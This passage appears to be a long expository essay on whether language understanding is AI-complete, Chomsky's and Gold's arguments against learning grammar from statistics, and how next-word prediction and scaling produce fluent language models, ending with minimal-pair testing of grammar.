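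Shieber also shows how a series of tests can provide evidence of a general ability. Suppose a judge picks k conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly in at least three quarters of them. If the machine could respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of its doing this well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The Turing test is therefore a much better measure of general conversational ability than its critics allow, provided the judge samples widely.

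A reduction needs an oracle that is right every time. A machine that passes Shieber's test may still fail in many possible conversations, and requests for difficult proofs are such a small share of those possible conversations that it could fail every one and still pass. For a few mathematical problems, mathematicians can rewrite any hard case as a handful of random ones, so a method that does well on average can be made to do well on every case. No one knows how to do this for conversation. Shieber was not trying to prove completeness, and he considers a perfect score the wrong standard for a test of intelligence because people also make mistakes.

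Typed conversation also leaves out abilities such as sight and movement. Yampolskiy lets the input string encode anything, including a video, and lets a helper program play the video for the person inside the oracle. That is reasonable for a human oracle, but the person is then using eyesight as well as language. Over a text link, a photograph would arrive as a million numbers, and a machine that answered like a person would say it couldn't make sense of them. Movement is even harder to put into words. Most people can tie their shoelaces, but hardly anyone could say how hard each finger pulls, so a machine that talked exactly like a person would not help control a robot's hand.

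### The missing theorem prover

In 2014, a participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* objected that talk of reduction made AI-completeness sound technical, but that they had never seen anyone describe how to use an AI with perfect language understanding to produce another that "proved theorems or philosophized". To the participant, the usual argument seemed to be that language and general AI are both very hard, so they must be the same problem. Another member, who was collecting the weakest argument in each chapter of Bostrom's book, chose the first chapter's assumption that AI-completeness was a real thing.

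The first critic also suggested that a reduction might work by teaching the machine in words, as we teach a child. This is the most promising candidate, since a course of lessons is a procedure that somebody could write down. But children learn from lessons because they remember them, combine them and apply them to new cases. A machine that understood each sentence but could do none of this would learn nothing from a geometry course. If we reply that it had not really understood the lessons, we are including learning and reasoning in the definition of "understanding".

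In the best reply in the discussion, another participant accepted this and wrote that "true" language understanding is AI-complete, but "in a rather trivial sense", because matching a competent speaker takes most of that speaker's other mental abilities. In 2007, Shipman had similarly called Turing's imitation game "practically the definition of AI-complete".

The idea can also be defended without requiring a reduction. The 2014 critic distinguished problems that people will probably not solve before they build superintelligence from problems whose solutions they could easily turn into general AI. Timothy Chow, who started the 2007 thread, had defined AI-completeness along the lines of the second. He called a problem AI-complete if the methods used to build a machine that solves it could also be used to build machines for any other problem that requires intelligence, even if the first machine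 were no use for those problems. Tic-tac-toe fails this test because knowing how to program it gives no clue about how to produce original mathematics, but Chow thought writing great novels was a defensible candidate.

This is a substantive claim about engineering, and it could be true or false of language. It is also loose, because Chow does not say how much the builders may change their methods before they count as different methods. Complexity theorists insist on that kind of limit. Mitch Harris, another contributor, felt that offering a very large neural network as a solution to an AI-complete problem would be "cheating". By Chow's definition it would not be, because a training method that worked for language and then for everything else would be what the term describes.

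### Two meanings of "understanding"

Whether all other AI problems reduce to understanding language depends on what "understanding" covers. In a narrow sense, understanding a statement or question only requires knowing what it means. People can understand Fermat's Last Theorem in this sense without being able to prove it, and there is no known way to get from this ability to the rest of intelligence. In a wide sense, a machine understands language only if it can also answer whatever people ask it. Other problems then reduce to understanding language because people can put them to the machine as questions.

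Even the wide sense of understanding has to be narrowed. "Will this program ever stop?" is a plain English question, but the halting problem proof rules out a machine that can always answer it. Answering every question that language can pose is therefore impossible for a machine, and far harder than an AI-complete problem. To be AI-complete, the task has to be limited to questions that people can answer. This is nearly Yampolskiy's definition of an AI problem, with the added restriction that the question and answer must fit into words. Language is then complete almost by definition, because understanding it already includes solving the other problems, and we can't infer from it which abilities machines will acquire first.

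The objection to self-improving AI works only if "understanding" means the same thing in its first two steps. An AI researcher plausibly must understand papers and instructions in the narrow sense, but nobody has shown that this takes full general intelligence. Understanding in the wide sense does take general intelligence, or something very near it, but AI research may not require that kind of understanding.

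## The linguists' case against learning grammar from statistics

Many linguists doubted that anyone could learn even the grammar of a language from statistical patterns in sentences. If they were right, training a machine on text alone could not make it fluent, because fluent writing has to be grammatical.

The case rests on three arguments. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, argued in 1957 that probability cannot separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who sees only correct sentences cannot always work out which language they come from. The poverty of the stimulus argument holds that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar without inborn linguistic constraints. These arguments apply differently to machines, which can read as much text as their builders can collect.

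### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared two strings of words:

*Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.*

*Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.*

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They read the first aloud with ordinary sentence intonation and the second like a list, and they remember the first more easily. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule out both on identical grounds, so speakers must be using something else to tell them apart. Similarly, someone who has never heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" knows at once that only "whale" can go there.

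The models Chomsky had in mind came from Claude Shannon's information theory. The simplest of them count how often one word follows another in a large sample of English. If "green" occurs 1,000 times and "house" comes next 20 times, "house" has a probability of 2% after "green". Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. If "ideas" never follows "green" in the sample, every sentence containing "green ideas" has a probability of zero.

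Fernando Pereira replied in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000) that a model need not give zero probability to everything missing from its training data. Raw counts fit the sample too closely, because many acceptable word pairs are absent from it by chance. The standard remedy is smoothing, which takes a little probability from the pairs that occurred and shares it among those that did not. In 1953, I. J. Good had already published a smoothing method that he and Turing developed.

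Smoothing removes the zeros, but it does not have to separate Chomsky's two strings. If every unseen pair gets the same small probability, the strings differ only in how common their first words are. Pereira therefore used a model that also groups words into classes. It estimates the probability of a word y after a word x by going through each class c:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | c)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the word after x comes from class c, p(y | c) is the probability that a word from that class is y, and Σ means adding up the results for all classes. Suppose that 80% of the words that follow "green" come from a class of mostly nouns, and that one in 1,000 words from this class is "ideas". This class alone gives "ideas" a 0.08% probability of following "green", even if nobody has ever written "green ideas".

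Such a model can be trained without grammatical labels such as "noun". Pereira gave his model 16 unlabelled classes, and a training procedure adjusted the probabilities to fit newspaper text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs would have 100 million entries, but a model with 16 classes needs only about 320,000 numbers, so it has to rely on patterns that many words share. Pereira's model made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order. A preference of 21 to 1 at each of the four steps between words would produce a ratio of that size.

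This meets the challenge, but the model looks back only one word, and Chomsky had a harder example in a footnote. A string begins "the man who", continues with a very long verb phrase, and ends "are here". Every short stretch could come from a grammatical sentence, but the whole is ungrammatical because "man" is singular. The gap between "man" and "are" can always be longer than the number of words a model looks back. Chomsky had shown a year earlier, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, that pairs such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or" can nest inside one another without limit, so no device with a fixed number of internal states can generate all the sentences of English and nothing else.

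That result limits devices with a fixed memory, but it does not rule out probabilities, since a grammar with nested phrases can have them too. Chomsky also conceded that a cap on sentence length would make a fixed-memory grammar possible, though too complex to be of much use or interest. That complexity gives a linguist looking for a revealing theory good reason to reject such a grammar, but it may not bother an engineer who only wants acceptable sentences.

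Chomsky also held that if we ranked all strings of a given length by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, expect much the same, because a string's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to want to say it. GPT-2, an early language model, assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences with the same intended message, one grammatical and one not. A machine that writes faces a similar choice, because it has to find a grammatical way to say something, not classify every possible string as grammatical or ungrammatical.

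Manning's *Probabilistic Syntax* (2003) lists a related complaint from Chomsky that probabilistic models mix grammar with knowledge of the world. "New York" is more frequent than "Dayton, Ohio", but not for any linguistic reason. Mixing the two is a drawback for someone trying to isolate grammar, but an advantage for a machine that has to decide whether Bar-Hillel's toy box was in a playpen or a writing pen.

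### Gold's theorem

Gold's theorem covers every possible learner, statistical or not. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences and learning as a guessing game. A teacher picks one language from a known collection and presents its sentences one at a time, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every sentence eventually appears. The teacher never tells the learner that a sentence or a guess is incorrect. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. To learn the whole collection, it has to succeed with every language in the collection and every permitted order of sentences.

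Gold proved that no learner can do this if the collection contains every finite language and even one infinite language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simple version of the proof, which a small example can illustrate. The sentences are "It was cold", "It was very cold", "It was very very cold" and so on. One language allows at most one "very", another at most two, and so on for every number. All of these are finite. One further language has no maximum, so it is infinite. The teacher can then defeat any learner as follows:

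1. The teacher repeats the sentences with at most one "very" until the learner guesses that the maximum is one. If the learner never guesses this, the teacher continues forever, and the learner has failed on that language.
2. Once the learner makes the guess, the teacher adds the sentence with two "very"s and continues until the learner guesses that the maximum is two. The teacher then moves on to three, and so on.
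3. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it fails on a finite language. If it never gets stuck, it changes its guess forever. By then the teacher is presenting the language with no maximum, and the learner never settles on it.

A learner that guesses "no maximum" early and sticks to it fails at step 1, because it never hears a sentence that contradicts its guess. Corrections from a teacher would solve the problem, because the learner could guess "no maximum" until the teacher rejected a sentence, which would leave only finitely many possibilities.

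*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) notes that children get few corrections and seem unwilling to use the ones they get. Many cognitive scientists therefore took Gold's theorem as evidence that children are born with a restricted set of candidate languages.

The difficulty in the theorem comes from how the candidate languages relate to one another, since each larger language contains all the sentences of the smaller ones. Johnson shows that several writers were also wrong to attribute it to the complexity of grammar. The languages in the example are extremely simple, and any single language, however complicated, is trivial to learn for a learner that always guesses it. A cleverer strategy or a better memory does not help, because the proof applies to any learner.

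Johnson's main objection is to the standard of success. Gold's learner has unlimited time but must succeed even if the teacher holds back longer sentences until the learner has guessed wrong. Children have only a few years, but they learn in ordinary surroundings and need only end up with something very close to the language around them. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that working calculators never run into.

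If sentences arrive at random, the learner can also draw conclusions from what it does not hear. Suppose speakers of the language with no maximum add each further "very" with probability one half. Three-quarters of their sentences then have at most one "very", so the probability that 100 sentences in a row do is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. A learner that has heard 100 such sentences can safely reject "no maximum".

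In *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, Horning (1969) studied grammars with nested phrases and a probability for each rule. He proved that a learner given only correct sentences, drawn at random, will almost certainly settle on the right grammar in the long run if it weighs each grammar's simplicity against its fit to the data.

Chater and Vitányi extended this approach to almost any source of sentences. They assumed only that a computable process, combined with random coin flips, generates what the learner hears. Their ideal learner looks for the shortest computer program that reproduces everything heard so far. In the "very" example, stating a maximum of one might make the program 20 bits longer, but the maximum saves about 0.4 bits per sentence because the program then assigns no probability to sentences that never occur. After about 50 sentences, the program with the maximum is shorter.

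With high probability, such a learner comes to predict the language accurately and to judge which sentences are grammatical. It can also continue a conversation in language indistinguishable from what it has heard, because it can use its predictions of what others would say to decide what to say itself. Chater and Vitányi added that real speakers have to express their own beliefs and goals, so the result concerns fluency more than understanding.

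Chater and Vitányi showed that correct sentences contain, in principle, enough information to learn a language, which many readers of Gold had thought impossible. They did not conclude that children can learn the way this ideal learner does, because it may need an unlimited amount of text, and no computer can run it, since there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program.

### The poverty of the stimulus

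Children do not have unlimited time or text. They master most of their native grammar by about the age of five, and the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Chomsky developed from the 1960s onward, is that they hear too little to do this by general learning alone. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set the argument out in steps. In simplified form:

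1. A child has to pick the correct grammatical rule from many possible rules.
2. The speech that the child hears is limited and fits several of these rules.
3. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the correct rule.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning method could do this from such evidence.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to the rule.

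The standard example is the yes/no question in English. Speakers turn "The man will leave" into "Will the man leave?" by moving the auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front. A child could infer either that the first auxiliary moves or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves. Both rules give the right result here and in nearly everything else the child hears.

The two rules give different questions for "The man who did read the book will leave". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?" According to Yang and colleagues, children consistently follow the second rule from about age four and a half, although they have hardly ever heard a sentence that shows which rule is correct.

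Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged premise 2 in 2002. They examined the standard examples, including this one, and argued that nobody had shown that children never hear the decisive sentences. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied the same year that such sentences are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues cite Legate and Yang's figure as less than 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children, and report 0.22% from their own count.

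These percentages are small, but children hear many sentences while learning a language, about 4.3 million by an estimate Johnson quotes. At 0.1%, about 4,300 of these would be decisive, and at 0.22%, about 9,400, or between two and five a day for five years. Whether that is enough depends on how efficiently children learn. Children may also learn from indirect evidence. In many other sentences, "the man who did read the book" acts as a single unit, for instance when "he" replaces all of it, and a child who notices this has a reason to prefer rules that apply to whole phrases.

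Pereira objected to the conclusion as well. Every learner needs some restriction on the rules it will consider, because otherwise it could fit any data and predict nothing. But the restriction need not be specific to language, since a general preference for simple explanations is also a restriction.

Counting helps less with other examples. English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?", but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" when they mean "Who do you want to laugh?" No correct sentence directly shows that the second is wrong, yet shortly before they turn four, children judge such sentences as adults do. Some linguists concluded that no number of correct sentences could teach rules like this. That stronger claim raises the same problem as Gold's theorem, which is how a learner can retreat from a rule that allows too much. Chater and Vitányi answer it the same way. A learner that often hears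 "wanna", but never in this position, can treat its absence there as evidence that it is not allowed.

### From children to machines

If Chomsky's argument about improbable sentences were sound, it would apply to machines as well as to children. Collecting more text would not help, because speakers keep producing new sentences, and a statistical model could not tell the grammatical ones from word salad. More text would not get around the usual argument from Gold's theorem either, since Gold's learner already has an endless supply. If that argument held, machines could learn a language from text alone only if engineers restricted the candidate languages in advance.

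The poverty of the stimulus would not stop even those machines from learning grammar, because the argument depends on how much a child hears. Yang and colleagues put this at less than 100 million words by the age of five, whereas language models typically train on billions. A construction that a child rarely hears can occur many times in that much text. Children might therefore need inborn knowledge of grammar while a machine with far more text does not, so a machine that becomes fluent after training on billions of words does not refute the claim about children. To test that claim, researchers have to train models on roughly as much language as a child hears.

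From the start, Chomsky's doubts concerned engineering, since the models he criticized came from communications theory. In *Three Models for the Description of Language*, he concluded that there was "apparently no significant approach to the problems of grammar in this direction". His claim was about grammar, though, and he allowed in a footnote to *Syntactic Structures* that, once the grammar is known, probabilistic models of how people use a language could be "quite rewarding". Someone who accepted this view could still expect statistical machines to be useful, but not to discover grammar for themselves.

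Gold's theorem belonged more directly to computer science. Levelt (1975) describes research on "grammatical inference", which looked for procedures to work out the grammar of an artificial language from samples, and complains that its researchers had little contact with those studying human language. Horning wrote the 1969 thesis at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Project. Shafer (2021) writes in *Language Identification in the Limit* that Gold's definition was a popular formal model of learning until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant introduced one that requires only a good approximation with high probability.

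The replies refuted the supposed proofs of impossibility but did not show how to build a fluent machine. Even Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), who defended learning from exposure, wrote that existing systems were "still very far" from acquiring a language that way, though they found the pace of progress encouraging.

Some critics kept their doubts after fluent models arrived. In 2023 Roni Katzir wrote that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models (quoted by Hu and colleagues). Chomsky dismissed ChatGPT the same year as a pattern predictor that cannot tell possible human languages from impossible ones, according to Wang and Ma's *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026). These objections concern whether such a machine knows a grammar in the way people do, and a machine that doesn't could still write grammatical English.

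## How predicting the next word produces fluent language

No computer can run Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner, but computers can learn to guess what comes next in a text. Engineers train language models to do this without supplying a grammar or a dictionary. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture that such a system ends up with lots of linguistic knowledge, but "it wasn't put in by people", as Wright (2026) recalls in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*.

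### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a set fixed in advance. OLMo 2, a small open model that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, has 100,278 possible tokens. In ordinary web text, its tokens average just under five characters.

The network takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule:

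P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Training uses a measure of how wrong each prediction was, called the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the logarithm is to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A token that was given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, a token given 1/64 has a loss of six bits, and a token given a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares the number of bits to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach the answer.

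Suppose a model reads "Salt dissolves in water." and gives the tokens these made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the text so far | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| dissolves | 1/64 | 6 |
| in | 1/2 | 1 |
| water | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about one in a million for the whole sentence, and adding the losses gives 20 bits. The average loss per token is the cross-entropy, here 4 bits:

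L = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is 2 to the power of L. In the example it is 2⁴ = 16, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

The network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) start out random. For each batch of training text, an algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After "Salt dissolves in", such a step raises the score of "water" and lowers the scores of the other tokens, especially those to which the model had given high probabilities. This process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. To write text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

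The average loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can be sure what follows "My sister's name is". A model does best there by assigning each name a probability that matches how often people write it. The average loss of a perfect predictor is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains after every pattern has been used.

### Why a lower loss takes more than grammar

A model can lower its loss a long way without any grammar. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon calculated how much simple regularities help. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, encoding each character would take 4.76 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.03 bits, and knowing the previous letter as well reduces it to 3.32. Using the frequencies of whole words reduces it to about 2.14, less than half the original figure.

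To reduce its prediction error further, a model has to use the order of words and then what the words are about. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a network that has learned that "Jefferson" and "Washington" often occur close together. With more training, it may produce both "Jefferson was President after Washington" and "Washington was President after Jefferson". Both sentences are grammatical, so a model that gives the true one a higher probability must have learned something about history.

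An OpenAI experiment shows that larger models learn more facts in this way. Researchers asked models of different sizes to name the first and second US presidents. The smallest did not seem to follow the question. Larger ones gave most of their probability to George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right, according to nost (2021) in *larger language models may disappoint you*.

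Other words depend on solving a problem:

*Rosa picked 23 apples, gave 8 to a neighbour and shared the rest equally among her three children, so each child got*

Suppose a text poses a sum about apples, and the next word is the answer, "five". Any number would be grammatical, and no fact about apples helps to predict the right one. A model that can't do the sum might give "five" a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of three bits, while the loss for a model that can do the sum is almost zero.

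A model could also memorize sums, but there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. Gwern argues that memorizing works at first, but that with enough varied examples a general method of adding becomes the more compact way to predict them all. Training would then favour the general method, even though the model is trained only to predict the next word.

### The argument that perfect prediction is AI-complete

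If each improvement in prediction takes more knowledge and reasoning, perfect prediction might take everything people know and can work out. The argument goes back to Shannon, who estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next character in a text. In one trial, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each guess. The guesser got 89 of 129 characters right, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another trial, the guesser kept trying until each character was correct, and got 79 of 102 on the first try.

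Shannon pointed out that the guesser's identical twin, guessing in exactly the same way, could reconstruct the passage from the number of attempts at each character. Most of these numbers are ones, so they take less space to store than the letters do, which makes good prediction a form of compression. Shannon then ran a longer experiment with passages from one book and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader knows the previous 100 letters.

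Two copies of a computer program can take the place of the twins. The sentence about salt has 24 characters, which normally take up 192 bits. A compression program that used the probabilities in the table could store it in about 21 bits.

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) proposed measuring machine intelligence by how well a program compresses text. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge as completing "Roses are". The best of seven compression programs needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, compared with an upper limit of 1.3 from experiments with people. Scrambling a novel by swapping letters, words or phrases reduced compression more for the better programs, which suggests that they had been using grammar and meaning.

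In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), Mahoney gave the argument a mathematical form. A machine that knows the probability of every text can find the probability of an answer a to a question q:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Suppose a question has a probability of one in a billion, and the question followed by "red" has a probability of 0.6 in a billion. Given the question, the answer "red" then has a probability of 60%. If a machine gives each answer with exactly the same probability as people do, a judge in a Turing test cannot tell its answers from a person's.

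This procedure reduces the Turing test to text prediction, and it is short enough to write down. But as with the earlier reductions to conversation, the hard part is left entirely to the oracle. The oracle predicts what people would write, even where they would be wrong. Turing's imagined contestant got a sum wrong by 100, and a perfect predictor would reproduce such slips as often as people make them. nost observes that much of the training task is working out which mistakes the current writer is likely to make.

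Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known informal version of this argument in March 2023. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. In a conversation that month with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he used the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the murderer. Sutskever argued that to predict the name better, a model has to understand more of the story.

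*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) raises the main objection, which is that networks this large can absorb so many statistical correlations that they might do nearly perfectly on a test without humanlike understanding. For instance, a model might predict the culprit in a novel by naming whichever character has seemed least suspicious. That method would fail on some novels, so its predictions could be quite good but not perfect. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim about a perfect predictor, but it does much more to weaken any inference of understanding from a good score on a particular test.

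### Why fluency came before reasoning

Real models are not perfect predictors, and the argument does not establish which abilities they will acquire as their predictions improve. The loss is a good indication of these abilities, because it is an average over all tokens and very few of them depend on hard reasoning.

In Sutskever's example, a model reads a detective novel and must predict the murderer's name. If there are ten equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer reduces the model's loss by about 3.3 bits. At about one bit per character, the total loss over a novel of 500,000 characters is about 500,000 bits, so solving the mystery reduces it by less than a thousandth of one percent. Following the plot also helps the model predict many other words, but the model could miss the solution entirely with almost no effect on its average loss.

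Even simple errors of meaning add little to a model's prediction loss. Gwern gives the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Choosing between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit of loss, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence. Failing to account for someone's death ten sentences earlier in a story adds even less on average.

Grammar matters in nearly every sentence. Suppose learning one grammatical rule lowers the loss by one bit per sentence, and learning one kind of reasoning lowers it by three bits but is needed in only one sentence in 10,000. The rule then lowers the average loss over 3,000 times as much as the reasoning does, and the model sees 10,000 times as many examples of it. The model will usually learn the rule first.

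Because the loss is logarithmic, improving a very poor prediction reduces it more than refining a good one. Raising the probability of the right word from 0.1% to 1% saves 3.3 bits, but raising it from 50% to 90% saves only about 0.8. According to nost, models therefore become passable at everything before they excel at any one thing. This helps explain why early language models could write plausibly on almost any subject.

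Scheibner and colleagues gathered some direct evidence about the order of learning by training a model with 1.7 billion weights and testing it at regular intervals. Its predictions from short stretches of text soon came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long stretches improved much more slowly. The experiment did not separate grammar from reasoning, but most grammatical rules apply within a sentence, while a plot or an argument usually runs over long stretches.

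The same study gives a reason to doubt that a human-level average score means human-level ability. Scheibner and colleagues tested four models with between one and eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. With 100 characters of context, their losses were already within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, though the comparison is rough because Shannon used a smaller alphabet and different texts. These models predicted ordinary text about as well as a person but were far worse at reasoning. A model's better predictions of names, dates and stock phrases can offset its worse predictions of arithmetic. Gwern claimed that a machine must understand if it predicts *every* text as well as a person does, and an average score cannot show that a model meets that condition.

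The gap between fluent sentences and coherent text was clear in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). nost describes a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film in which nearly every sentence is fluent. It starts like an accurate encyclopedia article, but later Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, Harry wakes up to find Dumbledore in the hospital wing, and the text turns into a cheerful film review.

Bigger models wrote more text before such a collapse, partly because small improvements add up. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being a glaring mistake, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none. If the chance is one in 10,000, the figure rises to 90%.

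Text also suits this method better than most other data. Rothschild (2024) points out in *Language and Thought* that 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about three. Writers leave out most of the detail that nobody cares about, so a network that predicts text can spend more of its capacity on people and events than one that predicts video, which has to deal with shadows and textures. This plausibly explains why general conversation arrived before equally general skill with video, an order few people had expected.

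### Scaling laws

Researchers found that the loss falls in a regular way as they use more computing power, larger networks and more text. These regularities are called scaling laws. For GPT-3 and its smaller versions, OpenAI's researchers fitted this curve, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* reproduces:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss per token, measured with natural logarithms, and C is the computing used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, so the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computing would lower it to 1.24. Each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much. The formula approaches zero, but the curve must eventually flatten because the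 loss can't fall below the entropy of text, which is greater than zero.

The best-known scaling laws, called Kaplan and Chinchilla, also help developers divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more text, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains. It is less certain why the curves are so regular. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) proposes that natural data contain increasingly rare patterns, and that a larger model trained on more data picks up rarer ones, each of which improves the average by less.

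The formula predicts the loss but not which abilities come with it. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do, or who could say which abilities would follow from a further fall in the loss. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included two tasks on which scores rose smoothly with size and two on which they jumped at around 100 billion weights. People who accepted the formula could therefore still disagree about what larger models would be able to do. In 2021 nost accepted that a perfect predictor would have most human abilities, but expected larger models to stay weak at abstract reasoning. Gwern thought that reasoning would emerge with scale. Later models have reasoned far better than nost expected, though their developers did not achieve this by scaling next-word prediction alone.

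### From predicting text to answering questions

A network trained only to predict the next word continues a text as a page on the internet might. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may add more quiz questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore add a second stage of training to teach the model to follow instructions. In the method behind ChatGPT, people judge sample answers, a second program learns to imitate their judgements, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that this program scores highly. Sutskever told Huang that this stage specifies how the model should behave and does not teach it new knowledge. GPT-3 was already fluent before anyone trained it to be an assistant.

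Reasoning took more work. In the same conversation, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever said that the model's reasoning was not yet as good as its other abilities, and that it improved when the model thought "out loud" by writing down its steps. From late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, largely through practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training gives weight to the steps that barely affect the average loss on ordinary text, and models have since become much better at reasoning. In a second interview with Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), Sutskever still thought that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

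## What trained models show about learning grammar

Chomsky's and Gold's arguments concerned what a statistical learner could achieve in principle. Over the past decade, researchers have been able to train language models and test what they learn in practice. Training models on billions of words shows whether a machine can learn grammar from text alone, but testing the argument about children requires models trained on far fewer words.

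### Testing a model with minimal pairs

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests both its grammar and its understanding of the word "grammatical", as Hu and colleagues point out. A model that had never been trained on text containing the word could have learned English grammar and still fail. Elliot Murphy and colleagues told chatbots to pretend that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, admit that even as professional linguists they were not sure how to answer.

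Researchers usually test a model on minimal pairs and count a pair as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing scores 50%. The most widely used collection, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar.

This method has a weakness, because the probability of a sentence also depends on its meaning. Hu and colleagues express the probability of a string of words s as a sum over every message m that someone might want to convey, and over whether the speaker follows the rules of grammar (g = 1) or makes a mistake (g = 0):

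P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here P(m) is how often people want to convey the message, P(g | m) is the chance that they follow the rules or the chance that they slip, depending on g, and P(s | m, g) is the chance that the result is s. Suppose people convey one message once in 1,000 sentences and another once in a million, and make a particular mistake one time in 100. The mistaken version of the common message then occurs once in 100,000 sentences, about ten times as often as the correct version of the rare message. For either message alone, the correct version is 99 times as common as the mistake.

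A badly matched pair of sentences can therefore make a model appear not to have learned a grammatical rule. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a model may reasonably give the second a higher probability because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

Hu and colleagues checked their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they mixed all the English sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they corrected for length and rare words. Within pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. That is a difference between a probability and a human judgement, but it doesn't show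 that the model has failed to learn the rule.

### Training on as much language as a child hears

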